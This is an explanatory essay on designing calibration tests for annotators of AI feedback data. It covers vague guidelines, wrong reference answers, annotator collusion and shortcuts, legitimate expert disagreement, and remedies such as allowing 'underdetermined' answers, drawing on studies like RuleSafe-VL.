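Gao and colleagues call the experimental evidence on peer prediction mixed. They cite three studies from 2011 to 2014 in which people reported truthfully, and a 2014 experiment in which people colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence of collusion compelling. They note that one of the more reassuring studies offered many possible answers, which makes collusion harder. If that explains the difference, people choosing between only two chatbot answers may collude more easily.

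Occasional checks against trusted answers have some support from practice. Wright and colleagues used them for peer grading in a large university class over three years and reported that the system worked well. But students who grade one another have different incentives from paid annotators and can be easier to supervise.

None of these experiments involved people comparing chatbot answers. Researchers have tested the proposed methods for preference data only on existing datasets and simulations, with careless annotators who mostly answer at random. A more relevant experiment would pay one group of annotators a flat rate and another by the corrected rule, then compare their accuracy on conflict items. If annotators in the second group agreed with each other more but were less accurate on those items, the corrected rule would be leading them to use the same shortcut.

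## What if the standard is unclear or the reference answer is wrong?

An annotator who misses a gold item may have misread the guideline or clicked the wrong button. But the guideline may be vague enough to allow another answer, or the reference answer may be wrong. A test that treats all these cases alike can exclude people who understand the criteria well, and can teach the others to guess what the test's author likes.

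### One item, two readings

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models judge whether chatbot responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline that omitted both topics.

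Suppose a calibration test asks whether this outline is factually reliable. An annotator who thinks only false statements make a response unreliable would pass it, because it contains none. One who thinks a reliable response must give a fair picture of established science would fail it, because it deliberately leaves out two central theories. OpenAI's o3 gave roughly the first answer and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the second. Both models had the whole document, but it doesn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

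If the reference answer is "fail", an annotator could answer "pass" for any of these reasons:

| Why the annotator answered "pass" | How the organiser could find out | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading: the annotator thought the only question was whether the parent got what they asked for | Ask which rule the annotator applied | Teach the rule |
| Slip: the annotator didn't notice that evolution was missing | Show a similar item later | Overlook it, unless it happens often |
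| Defensible reading: the annotator thought only false statements counted | See whether other good annotators give the same reason | Clarify the rule |
| Wrong reference answer: another rule lets users choose the topics, and the author of the test forgot it | Have a second expert answer without seeing the reference | Correct the answer and rescore everyone |

A few unclear items can decide who passes. Suppose a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 16, and the reference answers to four items depend on how the test's author reads a vague rule. Each annotator below applies one reading to all four. The last column shows the result if the organiser removes those items and requires 13 correct answers out of the remaining 16.

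| Annotator | Chance of passing with the unclear items | Chance of passing without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 85% of clear items, shares the author's reading | 92% | 79% |
| Right on 85% of clear items, prefers the other reading | 7% | 79% |
| Right on 75% of clear items, has learned the author's reading | 63% | 40% |

The first two annotators are equally good judges, but the second almost always fails. The third is a worse judge than either and usually passes. An annotator who fails and tries again will also learn that finding out what the author thinks is a better way to pass than studying the guidelines.

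Wrong reference answers do similar damage. On a two-choice test, an annotator who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20. If two of the reference answers are wrong, that chance falls to 55%. An organiser can look for such errors by checking which items the best annotators miss more often than the weakest do. But if the test's author has made the same mistake throughout, the annotators who score highest will be the ones who share it.

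### How much do written rules leave open?

Zhang and colleagues' three judges assessed 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48% of them, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues report that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the document, not from oversights. But the users' requests were designed to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably disagree less about everyday requests.

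In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues found similar problems with everyday conversations. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five AI models whether chatbot responses obeyed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

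Clearer wording can remove most of this disagreement. He and colleagues had a model apply five rules in 12 ways, such as narrowly or broadly, and measured how much the verdicts differed by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the 12 readings that lead to a particular verdict. *H* is 0 if all 12 lead to the same verdict, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. Another model then reworded the rules to lower *H*. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbade responses that "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

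The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it follows the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Yet most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a rule for consistency doesn't guarantee that it still expresses what its author wanted. An organiser who rewrites a guideline until everyone agrees could end up with a clear rule that nobody intended.

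Some questions remain open even if every rule is clear. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes cases where all the relevant principles favour the same response from cases where they conflict and cases where none favours either response. In the last two, annotators have to use their own discretion. A gold item with one correct answer therefore needs principles that agree or an order of priority, like the one in the Tencent guidelines. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the principles conflict or favour neither response in much of the data used to align models. Annotators sometimes disagree even when the principles agree, and the paper suggests that they have misread or ignored the text. Failing an annotator is easiest to justify in these cases.

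### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Organisers also need to decide whether they want everyone to apply the same standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the standard in the guidelines even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs this approach to enforce a policy on hate speech. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the organiser wants to know how these differ. A researcher needs this approach to study what different people find hateful.

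Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

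Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition didn't. People who received only the definition seem to have fallen back on their own views. Testing them against reference answers would mainly have selected people who happened to share the views of whoever wrote the answers. The experiment didn't measure whether the group with detailed guidelines applied them correctly.

A calibration test makes sense for prescriptive annotation, because annotators can get the standard wrong. Marking a descriptive annotator's opinion as incorrect makes little sense. The organiser can still check that the person read both responses and understood the question, but choosing people for their agreement with a reference would remove the differences the project is meant to record. Many AI feedback projects need both approaches. For example, a test should cover whether a response gives the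 correct dose of a medicine, but not whether annotators found its joke funny, because they can't be wrong about that.

### Should annotators be allowed to disagree?

The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when the people who disagree are competent and have good reasons. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

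They still disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on which quality they were scoring. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on attention deficit disorder.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response conveyed the limits of AI. Psychiatrist C gave high scores only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. Overall, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A's scores were all between 3 and 5, so they could have matched on at most 8% of responses. Each would have badly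 failed a calibration test for which the other had written the reference answers.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores erases coherent professional views. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given. Disagreement can also reveal a bias that a majority vote could hide. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

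The case for one standard is that a chatbot must, for example, either remind users that it is an AI or not, and it will behave unpredictably if its training data rewards both. A written standard also lets outsiders see what a developer has chosen and object to it. With descriptive annotation, an organiser often can't tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. Representing a population's views may also take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and most AI feedback projects use only a few.

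Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement about boundaries as irreducible, which seems too pessimistic for scoring purposes. One more sentence in the rubric, stating whether a response must include an explicit reminder, could have settled how both psychiatrists should score it. They might still disagree about which rule is better for patients, and a developer should hear their arguments before choosing one. The developer could collect opinions without imposing a rule, use them to write one, then train and test annotators on it. It should keep the original opinions in case the rule turns out to be bad.

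### Copying the author of the guidelines

Annotators can learn something the author didn't intend, even from clear guidelines. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test AI models. On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions followed the same simple pattern, such as starting with "What is". About 60.5% of the questions in the finished datasets followed it too.

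In a dataset about the duration of events, all three examples in the instructions used the phrase "how long", as did 87.6% of the collected questions. Workers could instead have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two datasets without showing any examples, the usual pattern was much less common, so workers had probably been copying the examples.

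The copying also affected AI models. When Parmar and colleagues trained a small model only on questions that followed the pattern, it scored an average of 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. A larger model had a smaller gap, 54.5 to 50.0.

These workers were writing questions, so the study doesn't show how often annotators pick up accidental patterns when they judge responses. But a guideline's examples can mislead annotators in the same way, and those who make this mistake will score well on the test if the guideline's author also chose gold items that share the pattern. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. A longer list isn't enough, since workers exaggerated the pattern in several datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples.

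Training by the organiser can also lead its own staff to judge differently from everyone else. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of chatbot responses. One group was highly educated internal staff who had been through several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first response was better, worse or equally good. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs.

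In the remaining quarter, one group preferred one response and the other called it a tie, so the groups rarely preferred opposite responses. Training may have taught the staff to notice small differences, or taught them which differences the company cared about. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the staff's education may also have mattered. Yan and colleagues call the staff experts, but they had no independent correct answers to check the staff's judgments against.

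They also compared both groups with GPT-4 on 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the staff on 64% and the outsiders on 44%. On 9% of these pairs, the staff differed from both GPT-4 and the outsiders. If the staff's verdicts served as reference answers, those pairs would be a good place to start looking for errors. The staff may have noticed something the others missed, but a second expert should check.

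### Fixing the guideline first

An organiser can ask annotators to find the unclear cases before anyone takes a test. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes three stages. Workers read the instructions and look for examples that the instructions don't settle. The organiser decides some of these cases and adds them to the instructions. Workers then label the data using the improved instructions, and the organiser repeats the first two stages if the results aren't good enough.

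Disagreement at this point is useful, and nobody should fail for it. If annotators in a pilot round split over the homeschool curriculum, the organiser can add a sentence about omissions to the guidelines and use a new item to test whether people apply it. But annotators at commercial suppliers already struggle with guidelines that change several times in quick succession, so it would be better to collect the problems, publish one revision and explain what has changed.

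*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, which helps diagnose missed items. If several annotators cite the right rule and still reach different verdicts, the rule is probably vague. If they cite a rule that the reference answer's author overlooked, the answer may need correcting.

Disputed items usually go to an expert adjudicator, but experts can disagree too, as they did when scoring news summaries. The adjudicator should therefore have to cite the evidence and the rule that support the answer, and be free to discard the item if nothing does.

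### Accepting more than one answer

Sometimes two answers are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare the usual forced choice with a method in which people mark every answer they consider reasonable. They describe how the recorded answers arise in three steps:

*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

Here θ gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "pass", only "fail", or both. *E* represents their mistakes, *F* is how they choose when they must pick one answer, and *O* is what the organiser sees.

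Suppose nobody makes mistakes, 40% of annotators think the homeschool curriculum should fail, and 60% think either verdict is reasonable. If those who accept both choose "pass" 90% of the time, 54% of the recorded answers will be "pass". The majority will appear to reject "fail", although every annotator considers "fail" reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five AI models as judges of toxic comments. The model that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for more than one reasonable answer. An organiser who selects human annotators by forced choice could make a similar mistake, though this experiment didn't test that.

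When the correct score on a five-point scale is unclear, a calibration test can simply accept two neighbouring scores. On a two-choice item, accepting both answers would give everyone credit whatever they chose. The organiser can instead ask annotators to select every defensible answer, and give credit for selecting both when both are defensible. The test then needs a balance of clear and unclear items, or annotators will learn to select both every time.

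### RuleSafe-VL and the answer "underdetermined"

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these remedies. The benchmark tests how well AI models apply social media rules to images with accompanying text. To build it, the researchers broke public policies into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as when one rule overrides another.

Before the main work, annotators independently labelled a pilot set that covered the main sources of ambiguity. They then discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator and refined the label definitions. Lu and colleagues explain that calibration was meant to give annotators consistent criteria for deciding when the evidence supports a rule, when one rule affects another, and when a verdict requires more information, "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases". They excluded the practice items from their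 agreement figures. In later independent work, two experts reached a kappa of 0.75 for classifying rules and 0.76 for classifying relations.

A case is "underdetermined" if missing information could change the verdict. For example, a platform may forbid a picture of a severe injury if someone posts it to shock people, but allow it in medical teaching. If the purpose isn't clear from the post, the correct answer is "can't tell yet." On the worksheet, annotators note the evidence, mark which rules apply, and then decide whether those rules lead to a single verdict. If they don't, the annotator is told the missing audience or purpose and decides again.

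With this format, a test can give credit for knowing what information is missing rather than for guessing the author's verdict. But annotators can also use "underdetermined" as a shortcut. Lu and colleagues deliberately made 1,248 of their 2,166 cases underdetermined, so a person who always gave this answer would be right 58% of the time. The shortcut is harder to use if the test also asks what is missing and checks whether the annotator's verdict changes once they find out.

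Lu and colleagues had two AI models each label every case twice, and experts reviewed the cases on which the four labels were not unanimous. The experts looked for an answer that the policy and the evidence supported, rather than simply accepting the majority's. Of the 1,161 cases they reviewed, they confirmed 651, revised 440 and removed 86. (These add up to 1,177, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) They therefore revised or removed more than a third of the disputed cases. They checked only a random 300 of the unanimous cases, so some errors shared by both models may have survived.

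Two experts who hadn't adjudicated the cases later worked through 450 items. They averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a measure of recognising underdetermined cases. An organiser who required a near-perfect match with the reference answers would have rejected them.

The "underdetermined" label covers missing facts, not vague rules. When a policy allowed incompatible interpretations that the experts couldn't resolve, they removed the case. This is sensible for a benchmark or a calibration test, but annotators will still meet such cases in their work. Lu and colleagues' annotators could flag a case for adjudication instead of forcing an answer. Annotators who must always choose between two responses can't do this, and may fall back on length or tone when the guidelines don't settle the choice.
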